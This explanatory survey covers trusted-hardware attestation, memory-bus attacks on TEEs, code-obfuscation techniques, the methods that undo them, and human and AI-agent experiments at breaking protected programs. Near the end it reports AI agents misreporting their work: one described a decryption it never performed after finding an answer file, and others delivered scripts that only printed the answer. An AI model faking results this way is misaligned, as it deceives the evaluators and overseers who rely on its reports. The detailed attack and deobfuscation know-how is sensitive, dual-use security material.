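With code signing, the customer's operating system verifies the developer's signature on a program, usually when installing or loading it. A valid signature shows who released the code, but not that the running copy is unchanged, because Bob can alter the program in memory after the check. It also doesn't show that the code is free of bugs.

Measured boot gives a distant verifier evidence about what a computer loaded when it started. The computer starts in stages, from its built-in firmware through a loader to the operating system. Each stage hashes the next before running it, and sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a tamper-resistant chip. Software can't set the TPM's registers to a value of its choice during normal running. It can only extend them:

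new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage).

If Bob installs an altered operating system, the loader records the system's hash in the TPM's registers before running it, so the altered system can't remove the evidence afterwards. To attest, the TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's challenge, using a key that stays inside the chip. The verifier compares the values with a list of acceptable ones, which someone has to update whenever the software changes.

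The signature proves what the machine loaded if the first stage had not been tampered with, since no earlier stage measured it. Seshadri and colleagues call this load-time attestation, because it can't detect attacks that happen after the software has loaded. They also pointed out in 2005 that TPMs relied on SHA-1, a hash function for which cryptographers had found a way to produce two files with the same hash. An attacker could make the chip record a good program's hash for a malicious one, and the only remedy was to replace the chip.

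*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) shows that checking firmware when it loads does not detect changes made while it runs. DICE, a scheme for small devices, derives an attestation key at startup from a device secret and a hash of the firmware, so altered firmware should get a different key. The researchers attacked a microcontroller while its legitimate firmware was running, again with return-oriented programming. Their malicious code copied the valid key into permanent memory and installed itself there. After a restart, it answered every later request with the old key instead of the new one.

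### Reports from inside the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that is meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is a part of one program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic for neural networks.

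A TEE can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The attestation contains a hash of the code at launch and can include the verifier's challenge. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the processor's maker. Alice could encrypt the valuable part of her trial program and have her server release the decryption key only to an enclave with a valid attestation. Collberg and colleagues described this hardware option in 1997.

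A valid report proves only that someone with a certified key signed its description of the code. If the key has leaked from the processor, the report is no longer evidence of what code is running. Even if the key is safe, the code may contain a bug that leaks its secrets, or the processor's own updates may be malicious. According to a timeline from Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash to verify signatures on microcode, the updatable instructions inside its processors, so an attacker could load malicious microcode beneath SEV-SNP.

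### Attacks on the memory connection

TEEs keep most of their data in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, so they encrypt it. In a conference poster on the TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) trace a weakness in this encryption to the move from personal computers to servers. The earlier version of SGX could detect altered memory and old data that an attacker had put back, but it handled at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel gave up those checks and adopted deterministic encryption. The same data at the same address now always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise when a value reappears at that address.

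In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Interposer | Cost | Systems affected | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive, records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active, redirects addresses | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
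| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive, records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia indirectly | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD |

WireTap extracted its key in about 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM came from a team including KU Leuven, whose earlier BadRAM attack had led Intel and AMD to issue software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer gets past those fixes by behaving normally at first. Its designers told The Hacker News (2025) that, at the flip of a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or restore its old contents.

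TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, the newer memory used by current servers. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They cite an earlier cost estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up, from Lee, Jung and colleagues' *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The attacker also has to control the operating system kernel. Schneier says the whole attack takes three minutes.

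The key leaks while the processor signs a report, and Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature. Signing requires multiplying by a secret one-time number, and the code speeds this up with a table of precomputed results. If it handles four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. The attackers record the ciphertext of each entry as the processor fills the table, then watch which entry it uses at each step. Every match reveals four bits, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number, and simple arithmetic then gives the private key.

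The researchers took the key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. With it, they could sign SGX and TDX reports for code running without protection. Nvidia's scheme relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine, so once they had forged that machine's attestation, they could present the attestation of a graphics processor in another computer as their own, without extracting a key from Nvidia's hardware. A web interface for a language model passed Nvidia's attestation while running outside any TEE.

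In the earlier calculation, C is the price of the equipment plus some skilled work, and c is close to zero because an attacker can sign any number of reports with one stolen key. A stolen key does more damage when machines share a secret. The Secret blockchain network, which had a market value of $57 million, stored the same master key in the enclave of every computer that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

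### Whose attack counts

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) repeated its 2021 statement that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise put physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP and announced no plans for a fix.

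This position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries mainly about malicious software or a rogue remote administrator. It is much less useful to Alice, because Bob owns the computer and so has the physical access that the makers exclude. He usually controls the kernel as well. Many blockchain projects face the same problem as Alice, because anyone can join them with a home machine whose attestation is valid.

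Intel recommends a memory mode with cryptographic integrity checks, available on its recent server processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't offer this mode as a remedy for passive recording. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors, and they expect interposers to remain a practical threat for the foreseeable future.

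Several blockchain projects have therefore begun to verify a machine's location. Some require proof that it is in a known cloud data centre, and a stricter version accepts only listed processors in places known to be secure. A key stolen from a listed processor would presumably still work, so these measures depend on the data centre's staff to keep attackers away from the hardware, even though many of the projects had adopted TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator.

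## Obfuscating transformations and the methods that undo them

Trusted hardware gives Alice little protection on a computer that Bob owns, so she may have to rely on making the program itself hard to read. Four well-known transformations each hide something different, and the licence check is long enough to show all of them. Number the days of the year so that 17 August is day 229. A 30-day trial that ends then began on day 199, and the check is:

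```c
if (day > start + length) abort();
run();
```

Tigress, an obfuscator by Collberg and colleagues, can apply all four. It turns a C program into another C program that does the same thing, and users can choose among protections for data, for control flow and against analysis tools (An, Lee and Cho, 2026, *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation*). Most of the experiments below used Tigress.

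### Opaque predicates

An opaque predicate is a condition whose result the protector knows in advance but an analyst must work to find out. For any whole number x, either x or x + 1 is even, so x(x + 1) is always even:

```c
if (x * (x + 1) % 2 == 0) {
    if (day > start + length) abort();
} else {
    start = start - day;      /* never runs */
}
run();
```

An opaque predicate hides which code is real, because a disassembler shows both branches. According to Bardin (2017), the false branch is meant to waste the analyst's time and effort. Each test adds a few instructions, and the junk code takes up space.

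The protector has to choose conditions that remain true in computer arithmetic. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) lists x² ≥ 0 as a common pattern, but in signed 32-bit arithmetic the square of 50,000 wraps around to a negative number. By contrast, x(x + 1) is always even, even after wrapping. Simple formulas like these are also easy to recognise once an analyst has seen them a few times. A sturdier version by Collberg and colleagues builds a graph in memory while the program runs and bases its branches on properties of that graph. The obfuscator sets those properties when it designs the graph, but working them out from the code can be very hard.

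### Control-flow flattening

Flattening cuts the program into blocks and puts them all inside one loop. A variable records which block comes next:

```c
int state = 3;
while (1) {
    switch (state) {
        case 1: run(); return;
        case 2: abort();
        case 3: if (day > start + length) state = 2;
                else state = 1;
                break;
    }
}
```

Flattening hides the order of the blocks but leaves the date comparison as readable as before. In a diagram of the original program, an arrow leads from the date test to the abort. In the flattened version, every block returns to the same central switch, so Bob has to follow the values of `state` to see which block leads to which. The program also has to go through the switch once more for each block, which takes negligible time in a check that runs once but slows a busy loop significantly.

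### Mixed boolean-arithmetic expressions

A mixed boolean-arithmetic (MBA) expression hides a calculation by combining ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. The standard example is

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y),

where ⊕ is exclusive or and ∧ ("and") gives 1 only where both bits are 1. Exclusive or adds each pair of bits without carrying. The "and" marks the places that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left. With 199 and 30, the exclusive or is 217 and the "and" is 6, and 217 + 12 = 229. The licence check becomes:

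```c
if (day > (start ^ length) + 2 * (start & length)) abort();
```

The protector can then rewrite the operations in the result, and repeat. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (Menguy, Bardin and colleagues, 2021) reports that three rounds in Tigress make x + y about 800 times larger. *Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues, 2017) reproduces an eight-line formula, taken from a commercial copy-protection system, that computes only x ⊕ 92 for any one-byte x. Finding the shortest equivalent of such a formula is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

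### Virtualization

Virtualization translates the code into instructions for a processor that the protector has invented, and ships an interpreter for that processor with the program. The licence check might become:

```
10 01    push start
10 02    push length
20       add
10 03    push day
30 08    if the last value is larger, jump to abort
```

The interpreter fetches a numeric code, decodes it and jumps to a short routine called a handler, which performs the operation and moves on to the next code. An attacker's disassembler shows only the interpreter. The codes look like data, and each copy of the program can use a different set.

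Commercial obfuscators add further obstacles. A handler may unscramble each instruction with a key that changes as the program runs, so Bob cannot alter one instruction without rescrambling all the later ones. VMProtect, one such product, also duplicates its handlers. Blazytko and colleagues counted 449 handlers in one recorded run, 12 of which added 8-bit numbers.

The compiler can undo an attempt to hide the interpreter's structure. Tigress can replace the central switch with a jump from the end of each handler straight to the next. An and colleagues found that the compiler merged these nearly identical jumps into a single block, which their tool located by looking for the block with the most exits. The tool found all the main parts of the interpreter in three small programs. When the compiler optimised heavily, the tool still found the central block and the handlers but not the points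 where the virtualized region began and ended.

Virtualization adds by far the most overhead of the four transformations. In *Loki*, Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2022) measured four obfuscators, including their own, on five cryptographic routines. The ranges below compare each protected routine with the original.

| Obfuscator and setting | Times slower | Times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Tigress | 51–261 | 2–4 |
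| Loki | 301–482 | 18–51 |
| Themida, fastest setting | 203–1,388 | 38–59 |
| Themida, strongest setting | 2,428–11,695 | 47–85 |
| VMProtect, fastest setting | 1,321–2,524 | 21–44 |
| VMProtect, strongest setting | 5,806–15,411 | 37–59 |

Vendors accept such slowdowns because they protect only small parts of a program. When Schloegel and colleagues used Loki on the routine that decrypts a DVD's key in the VLC media player, it ran about 318 times slower, but this delayed the start of the film by less than a millisecond.

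### Running a program on unknowns

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs. At each branch, the tool passes the condition to a solver, which either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. For the opaque predicate above, the solver looks for an x that makes x(x + 1) odd. Both factors would have to be odd, which is impossible for consecutive numbers, so the tool deletes the branch that can never run.

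The tool also undoes flattening. The variable `state` starts at a known value, 3, so there is only one way through the switch. The only real choice depends on `day`, and the tool reports that the program aborts if `day` is greater than `start + length` and runs otherwise. Before Bob understands anything else about the program, the solver can give him a date on which it will run.

MBA expressions resist this method better. The tool recovers a correct formula for the expiry date, but it may be the obfuscated formula, hundreds of symbols long. The other weakness is path explosion. A program with 20 independent decisions has about a million paths, and each adds work for the solver. Mohseni and colleagues cite a measurement by Banescu and others in which the solver needed about 7.5 seconds for a problem taken from an unprotected program and 438 seconds after virtualization and flattening. The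 attack took about 58 times as long but still finished in under eight minutes. Researchers have also begun to combine symbolic execution with language models. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) describes giving a language model the constraints and test inputs that symbolic execution produces.

### Simplifying a recorded run

A virtualized program spends most of its time fetching and decoding instructions from an invented instruction set. This work does not depend on the program's input, so an attacker can record a run and remove the fetching and decoding steps from the recording.

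In *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code* (2015), Yadegari and three colleagues developed a general method of this kind to recover the control flow of obfuscated malware. As Blazytko and colleagues describe it, the method tracks individual bits to find the instructions that help compute the program's outputs. It also treats memory locations as constants if they hold the same value every time the recorded run uses them. Standard compiler optimisations then shrink what is left. Yadegari's team tested the method on 44 samples and judged the results by their similarity to the original programs, which does not establish that a recovered program behaves correctly.

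In *Symbolic Deobfuscation* (2018), Salwan, Bardin and Potet set a stricter goal: a working program without the interpreter. An analyst first identifies the inputs by hand. The tool then follows four steps:

1. It runs the program and marks every instruction that depends on the inputs.
2. It turns those instructions into formulas and replaces everything else with the actual values from the run. For example, (1 + 2) × (x + (6 ⊕ 3)) becomes 3 × (x + 5).
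3. It asks a solver for inputs that lead down other paths, and repeats the first two steps for each.
4. It joins the paths into one program and compiles it.

For the licence check, the input is the date. Only the comparison depends on it, so the interpreter vanishes in the second step.

Salwan and colleagues protected 20 hash functions with 46 Tigress settings each and recovered all 920 resulting programs. They compared the outputs of the recovered and protected versions on about 4,000 inputs and found no differences. Protection had increased the average program from 196 machine instructions to 1,205, and the recovered versions averaged 119. About 80% of the samples took less than five seconds. The slowest, which had two nested interpreters, took 70 minutes.

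They also attempted the Tigress challenges, a public set of 35 virtualized hash functions in seven groups of five. Only one group had been solved before. The tool solved that group and four more, 25 programs in all. One of them executed 140 million instructions, which the tool reduced to 320 in just over two hours. The tool could not handle the remaining ten programs, which generate some of their machine code while they run.

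Hash functions suit this attack unusually well. All 20 had only one or two paths, and the method guarantees a complete result only for programs with few paths, say fewer than 100. It also assumes that the input never determines which memory address the program reads. A word processor would not meet these conditions, but a licence check does, and vendors tend to virtualize short, self-contained routines of that kind.

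Nesting interpreters lengthens the attack, because the attack's running time grows in proportion to the number of instructions executed. But the program slows down at the same rate. In the lighter settings of these tests, one interpreter slowed the MD5 hash function by a factor of 10, two by 100 and three by 6,800. Salwan and colleagues still solved the triple version by renting a larger machine. The slowdown affects every customer on every run, while Bob has to do the analysis only once.

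### Learning code from its answers

Program synthesis reconstructs a formula from its inputs and outputs without analyzing its code, so the length of the obfuscated version makes no difference. Suppose Bob runs the obfuscated expiry formula on several pairs of inputs: 199 and 30 give 229, 5 and 3 give 8, and 100 and 1 give 101. A synthesis tool then searches for a short formula that fits these results. Multiplication fits none of them, exclusive or fails on 5 and 3, and addition fits all three.

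Syntia searches for a formula the way some game-playing programs choose moves. It builds the formula piece by piece, completes each unfinished version at random, and concentrates on the versions whose outputs come closest to the recorded ones. Blazytko and colleagues tested it on 500 random formulas that Tigress had turned into MBA expressions. It recovered 448 in one run and 489 after four more, at about four seconds per formula. On commercial obfuscators, it recovered 190 of 196 arithmetic and logic handlers in VMProtect and 34 of 36 in Themida. However, these handlers accounted for only about a fifth of the recorded VMProtect run. Most of the rest was control flow and housekeeping, which these figures don't cover.

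Menguy and colleagues found that the test had been easy. Only 216 of the 500 formulas were really different, since many differed only in their variable names. On a new set of 1,110 more varied formulas, with a minute per formula, Syntia's success rate fell to about 34%. The random completions were a poor guide because a small change to a formula can alter its outputs completely. Their own tool, Xyntia, always works with a complete formula. It changes one part at a time, keeps changes that bring the outputs closer, and returns to the best formula so far when it gets stuck. Xyntia recovered about 95% of the set, and a solver proved that 90.6% matched the originals exactly.

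Adding MBA expressions, opaque predicates or extra paths to the same formulas left Xyntia's success rate between 94.7% and 95.4%. Synthesis still has weaknesses. Bob must first find the right piece of code and identify its inputs and outputs, and formulas with large constants are hard to guess. A tool that takes 100 samples, as Xyntia does, will also almost certainly miss code that reacts to only one serial number in a billion.

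### How defenders responded

To stop symbolic execution, a defender can multiply the paths. Ollivier and colleagues proposed protections of this kind in 2019. A simple illustration copies a value by counting up to it:

```c
int n = 0;
while (n < day) n++;
```

At the end, `n` equals `day`, but the loop has created a separate path for each of the 365 possible dates. Four inputs treated this way give almost 18 billion combinations. The solver could rule out the false branch, but it cannot rule out these paths because each one can occur. An attacker also cannot discard the loop as interpreter machinery, since it depends on the input. One such loop already creates more than the hundred or so paths that Salwan and colleagues' tool can cover completely.

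An optimising compiler can detect and remove a loop this simple. Schloegel and colleagues argue that automated tools can also strip out some protections against symbolic execution and taint analysis, and that others slow the program too much. Path multiplication doesn't help much against synthesis either, since Menguy and colleagues' own version made almost no difference to the synthesis tool Xyntia.

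To stop synthesis, the defender has to make the calculation itself complicated, not just its wording. Menguy and colleagues split a simple operation into handlers that are each hard to guess. For arbitrary complicated formulas A and B,

x + y = (x + y − A) + (A − B) + B,

and each bracket, as well as the final B, becomes a separate handler. With an hour per handler, Xyntia recovered 13 of 15 in a mild version, 3 of 15 in a stronger one and 1 of 15 in the strongest. On average, the three versions used 21, 39 and 258 operators for each original one. If Bob realises which handlers belong together, however, he can sample their combined output and find x + y again.

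A defence with less overhead merges several operations into one handler, which adds, subtracts or multiplies depending on a further input. Xyntia failed on handlers with more than three nested conditions, even when the researchers chose its samples to cover every case. But symbolic execution handles merged operations easily, so the defender also needs path multiplication. Papers rarely test both sides like this. De Sutter and colleagues found that only 7 of 571 papers introduced a technique and also measured countermeasures an opponent might adopt.

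Each handler in Loki contains three to five different calculations, and a key selects one. The calculations are longer than usual, so one might be `start + length - day`, which combines three values where an ordinary interpreter would combine two. Loki then disguises all of this with MBA expressions, drawn from a database of 843,467 and applied 20 to 30 times over. Schloegel and colleagues built an attack tool tailored to both Loki and Tigress and gave it the location of every handler.

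| Attack | Recovered in Tigress | Recovered in Loki |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis with Syntia, 10,000 calculations | 68% | 19% |
| Symbolic execution, 7,000 handlers, key known | 31% | 18% |
| Symbolic execution, 7,000 handlers, key unknown | not applicable | 0% |

Tigress also merges calculations, but they are usually independent, so an attacker can learn each output separately. Its MBA expressions were also repetitive. After simplification, Loki's handlers contained 5,482 different expressions, while the 7,000 Tigress handlers contained only 16, which an attacker could undo with 16 rules.

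Loki's 19% is probably too favourable. The test used Syntia, which had done far worse than Xyntia on the harder set of formulas, and limited each attack to one hour. The prototype did not support control flow, so it could hide the licence check's arithmetic but not the branch that follows. These experiments also measure only automated attacks, whereas in practice it is usually people who break obfuscation.

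### Guessing the original

Andrew Appel asked how hard deobfuscation can be in principle. No tool can determine, for every program, whether a shorter program does the same thing. A tool that could would shrink every program that never stops to a one-instruction endless loop, and so would reveal whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs.

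Appel (2002), in *Deobfuscation is in NP*, pointed out that the attacker has an advantage here, because he may know how the obfuscator works. Call the original program S, the obfuscator F and its secret key K, which can be the random seed behind its choices. The protected program is

P = F(K, S).

The attacker guesses the source program S and the key K, runs the obfuscator on them and compares the result with the protected program P. If the two are identical, S behaves just like P. This puts deobfuscation in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

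The argument assumes that F preserves the program's behaviour and runs in polynomial time, and that the attacker has a copy of F. The lengths of S and P must each be at most polynomial in the other, and the key must not be much longer than the program. Real obfuscators easily meet the limits on size and speed, since customers would not accept a program that grew or slowed down without bound. The assumption that the attacker has a copy is more doubtful, because a vendor may keep its obfuscator private or add changes by hand. Appel assumes, as cryptographers do about ciphers, that a method many people use will eventually leak, whereas keys are easy to replace.

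Bob can quickly check a correct guess, but this argument gives him no practical way to find one. If the original is 100 bytes long and the key has 128 bits, there are 2⁹²⁸ combinations, or about 10²⁷⁹. By the same reasoning, breaking an ordinary cipher is in NP, since an attacker can guess the message and key and check them by encrypting again. Good ciphers are still secure. Appel accepted that the bound is weak. He found it worrying mainly because many other exact questions about programs have no general solution.

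He also predicted that attackers who knew an obfuscator's algorithm could build tools tuned to it. Such a tool could exploit the 16 expressions in Tigress, for example. Bob doesn't need the obfuscator's source code. Blazytko and colleagues studied VMProtect and Themida by protecting their own program with the commercial versions, so they knew what the handlers should compute.

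## What obfuscation costs an attacker: experiments with people and AI agents

In most tests of deobfuscation tools, the researchers already know which routine to attack. An attacker has to find the licence check, choose tools and decide when to try a different approach. Vendors want to know how much obfuscation lengthens this whole process, but researchers have seldom measured it.

### Measuring cost instead of strength

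De Sutter and colleagues reviewed 571 papers, the latest from 2022, and recorded 113 details of how the researchers in each paper tested their work. Of these papers, 248 dealt with obfuscation for legitimate software and included a working version of the obfuscation.

| What the researchers measured | Share of the 248 papers |
|---|---|
| Cost, such as running time or file size | 79% |
| Potency | 39% |
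| Resilience | 16% |
| Stealth | 8% |
| No measure of strength at all | 37% |

In the survey, potency covers analysis of the protected code, and resilience covers attacks on the obfuscation itself, whether a person or a tool carries them out.

A protection's overhead is easy to measure from running time and file size. Its strength is harder to measure because it depends on what an attacker does. In 54% of the 248 papers, the researchers tried no analysis tool on their protected programs, and in another 22% they tried only one. The most popular measure of strength was code complexity, which two pointless tests in the code can double. Researchers also tested countermeasures to their own new technique in only seven of the full 571 papers (1.2%). This is a serious gap because attackers look for the easiest way in, and blocking one route achieves little if a slightly different one stays open.

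The test programs were often unrealistic too. About half of the sample sets in the papers on legitimate software included toy programs, typically a single function for sorting or hashing, and more than half of those sets contained only toy programs. Commercial products rarely appear, partly because vendors' licence agreements forbid independent researchers to publish evaluations.

The survey lists about 20 experiments with people, most of them students. By the survey's count, only three experiments involved professional security experts, and only five papers reported experiments that lasted a full working day.

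### Students against renamed and padded code

Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) ran the largest set of student experiments, reported in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*. They asked 74 students at four universities to attack two Java programs of just over 1,000 lines each, a car-racing game and a chat client. The students worked on decompiled code, as a real attacker would, and could use a debugger. Some tasks tested understanding, such as finding the lines that count a car's laps. Others required a change, such as giving the car unlimited fuel, which the researchers checked by running the program.

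Each experiment compared two versions of the code. One obfuscation replaced the names in the program with random ones. The other added opaque predicates and junk code, which more than tripled the program's length. The table gives the results for the tasks that required a change, with times averaged over successful attempts only.

| Obfuscation and students | Success, original code | Success, obfuscated code | Minutes, original | Minutes, obfuscated |
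|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 10 master's students | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Renaming, 22 PhD students | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Opaque predicates, 16 master's students | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Renaming made students fail more often, and correct answers about the code took them about 2.6 times as long. Opaque predicates slowed successful changes by about half but did not reduce the number of successes. In a direct comparison, undergraduates took an average of 33 minutes to answer questions about renamed code and 18 minutes to answer questions about code with opaque predicates. Only 2 of their 38 attempts to change either version succeeded.

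The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest why the simpler technique did better. Names help an attacker find the right part of the program, and once the students had found it, few had trouble changing it. Opaque predicates left the names in place, and anyone who ran the program could see which branches it used.

These results don't transfer directly to the trial program. Stripped machine code has no names left to obscure, so renaming mainly protects programs in languages like Java. The opaque predicates were also weaker than usual. Existing tools produced code that made decompilers fail, so Ceccato and colleagues wrote a version that a decompiler could handle. This made the experiment possible but removed an obstacle that a real attacker would face.

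The fastest student may also matter more than the average one, since one fast attacker can publish a crack for everybody. On one question about the chat client, the fastest correct answer took 1 minute with the original code and 25 minutes with renamed code. Among the PhD students, however, the best time on renamed code matched or beat the best time on the original in four of eight tasks.

Obfuscating a program's data may have a larger effect. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella, 2016) tested one such technique, VarMerge, on two C programs. Students completed a sixth as many successful attacks per unit of time on the protected versions as on the unprotected ones.

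### Professional attackers

The European research project Aspire gave researchers a rare chance to study professionals. Three companies in the project, Nagravision, SafeNet and Gemalto, protected their own Android apps with Aspire's tools and had security testers attack them. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues analysed the testers' reports in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017). One team had to defeat a media player's copy protection, another had to forge a licence key, and the third had to log in to a one-time-password system without valid credentials. The apps ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines of source code.

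The teams worked full-time for 30 days, according to *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*, the longer account by Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues. The companies ruled out video and screen recording and kept the size of the teams confidential, though De Sutter and colleagues count six professionals in all. None of the written reports gave the share of time spent on each activity, so the study describes how professionals work but does not measure how much the protections delayed them. The researchers had also helped develop the protections they studied.

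The professionals first tried to narrow the problem to a small part of the code, then took what Ceccato and colleagues call the path of least resistance. They used a debugger to replace functions with their own versions, fed the program false values, and wrote a loader that could run a protected library by itself. They also customised their tools, which academic researchers seldom do when testing obfuscation. Some of their obstacles were unrelated to the protection, such as Android's limits on network access and file size.

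Aspire also published eight small programs and offered €200 to the first person to break each one. Every program checked a 64-character key, and each participant's copy had a different key. One experienced amateur broke five of the eight, including a virtualized program and one with obfuscated control flow. All five could run without a server. The other three relied on one. Two downloaded some of their code or data while running, and the third sent the key to the server one character at a time for checking. This is weak evidence, since there were only eight programs, the prize was small, and the amateur may have lost interest, but the results fit the old advice to keep the valuable part of a program on Alice's machine.

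### Agents reading unprotected code

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a disassembler and choose its next step based on the results. Testing agents on compiled programs with no added protection helps separate the effect of obfuscation from that of ordinary compilation.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 48 people from an earlier study. Both groups analysed the same two small programs, one with a custom network protocol and one that managed encrypted files. They could read the code in IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler and decompiler, but could not run it. Each program had seven things to discover, and each model made five attempts.

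The ten best human analysts, whom Doria and colleagues chose by points per minute, averaged 6.7 points on the first program and 5.5 on the second. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.8 and 6.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.6 and 6.0, and Kimi K3, whose weights are public, scored 6.6 and 6.2. Other models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 2.2 and 3.2. The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, while the analysts took 75 and 47 minutes, so the models were four to seven times faster than people who were already fast.

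The researchers then changed the decompiler so that it returned the original source code. This raised the three strongest models' scores by only 0.27 and 0.07 points. Compilation alone hid almost nothing from these models on these programs, although their scores were already close to the maximum and could not have risen much. Some of the models may also have seen the programs' source code in training, since it was public before their training ended.

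*BinDeobfBench* adds obfuscation but tests older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on a narrower task. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, turned 2,092 programs into about 2.1 million obfuscated versions and asked models to clean up the decompiled code. At the heaviest level of obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% for preserving the program's meaning, compared with 58.3% for a model trained specifically for deobfuscation. The score combines two measures of similarity to the original code, so a high score does not guarantee that the recovered program would work.

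### What Tigress adds to the bill

*The Cost of Understanding*, published in April 2026 by the malware analysts at Elastic Security Labs, measured what obfuscation costs an attacker. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a small program that accepts one eight-character password. The program contains only a scrambled form of the password and a number from which it derives the scrambling keys, so the agent had to work out the algorithm and reverse it. The agent could read the program in IDA Pro and write its own scripts, but it could not run the program. Another copy of the model supervised the attempts and stopped any that seemed stuck.

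The researchers made 22 versions, 21 of them protected with Tigress. Two attempts hung for technical reasons. The agent solved 8 of the other 20, including the unprotected version. It solved four of the six versions with a single transformation and three of the six with a pair, but none of the seven with heavier combinations, such as one interpreter nested inside another.

Elastic Security Labs then retested six of the protected versions that the agent had solved, this time with Tigress's most aggressive settings. The agent solved all six again.

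| Protection | Default: cost | Default: minutes | Strongest: cost | Strongest: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.43 | 2 | $0.36 | 2 |
| MBA | $0.47 | 2 | $0.71 | 4 |
| Flattening | $1.27 | 7 | $1.69 | 10 |
| Virtualization | $6.00 | 25 | $5.07 | 26 |
| Encoded constants and MBA | $1.08 | 6 | $1.21 | 7 |
| Flattening and MBA | $1.47 | 8 | $6.60 | 35 |
| Virtualization and MBA | $3.85 | 19 | $5.96 | 28 |

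Virtualization multiplied the cost of the attack by 14, but only from 43 cents to about $6. Adding MBA expressions to virtualization appeared to make the attack cheaper, possibly because the table gives only one result per setting. Stronger settings increased the cost most when flattening was combined with MBA. The researchers attribute this to the size of the resulting function, whereas Tigress's virtualization handlers remain small and easy to read.

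The agent's failures are less conclusive than its successes. With two nested interpreters, it recovered the outer one's handlers and instructions before using up most of its budget, and the researchers thought it might have finished with more money and a little guidance. Newer Claude models have also come out since April.

### Agents that can run the program

In 2026, Quarkslab, a security company that develops obfuscation, tested agents with far more freedom. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and the later ones used Opus 5. The agents had to recover hidden text from programs protected with flattening, MBA expressions and opaque predicates. The programs were built for a different type of processor than the test machine's, but the agents had emulators and debuggers and could run any part of the code.

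The agents used nearly the same method every time. They found the encrypted text and the routines that decoded it, copied those routines into a Python script and ran them. If the code was too tangled to copy, they ran it in an emulator. Quarkslab saw agents bypass protections but never undo one. Recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average, so the company set a limit of 80 minutes. Quarkslab describes the trial as exploratory and gives no success rate.

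The company concludes that AI has not broken obfuscation, because its agents never deobfuscated anything. The company develops obfuscation, so this conclusion benefits it. It would not reassure a customer whose secret text was extracted in under an hour, because the customer bought protection for the text, and an attacker who has it doesn't need readable code.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. One agent found a file containing the answers and then described a decryption it had never performed. Others delivered scripts that supposedly emulated the program but only printed the answer. In some of these cases the agent had solved the problem by another method, and in others it had reused an answer from a similar task. A tester who checks only the final answer would count all of these as successes.

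### Why the agents' results differ

Permission to run the program makes a large difference. Elastic Security Labs had Claude write new obfuscation and tested it against fresh copies of the same model. One version wrapped the password program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each holding part of the key to the next. The program unwraps itself in about 55 milliseconds. The agent worked out the scheme, but because it couldn't run the program, it had to repeat every step in Python, and it reached the $10 spending limit after 56 minutes. An agent that could run the program would let the program unwrap itself, so Elastic expects the defender's advantage to be short-lived.

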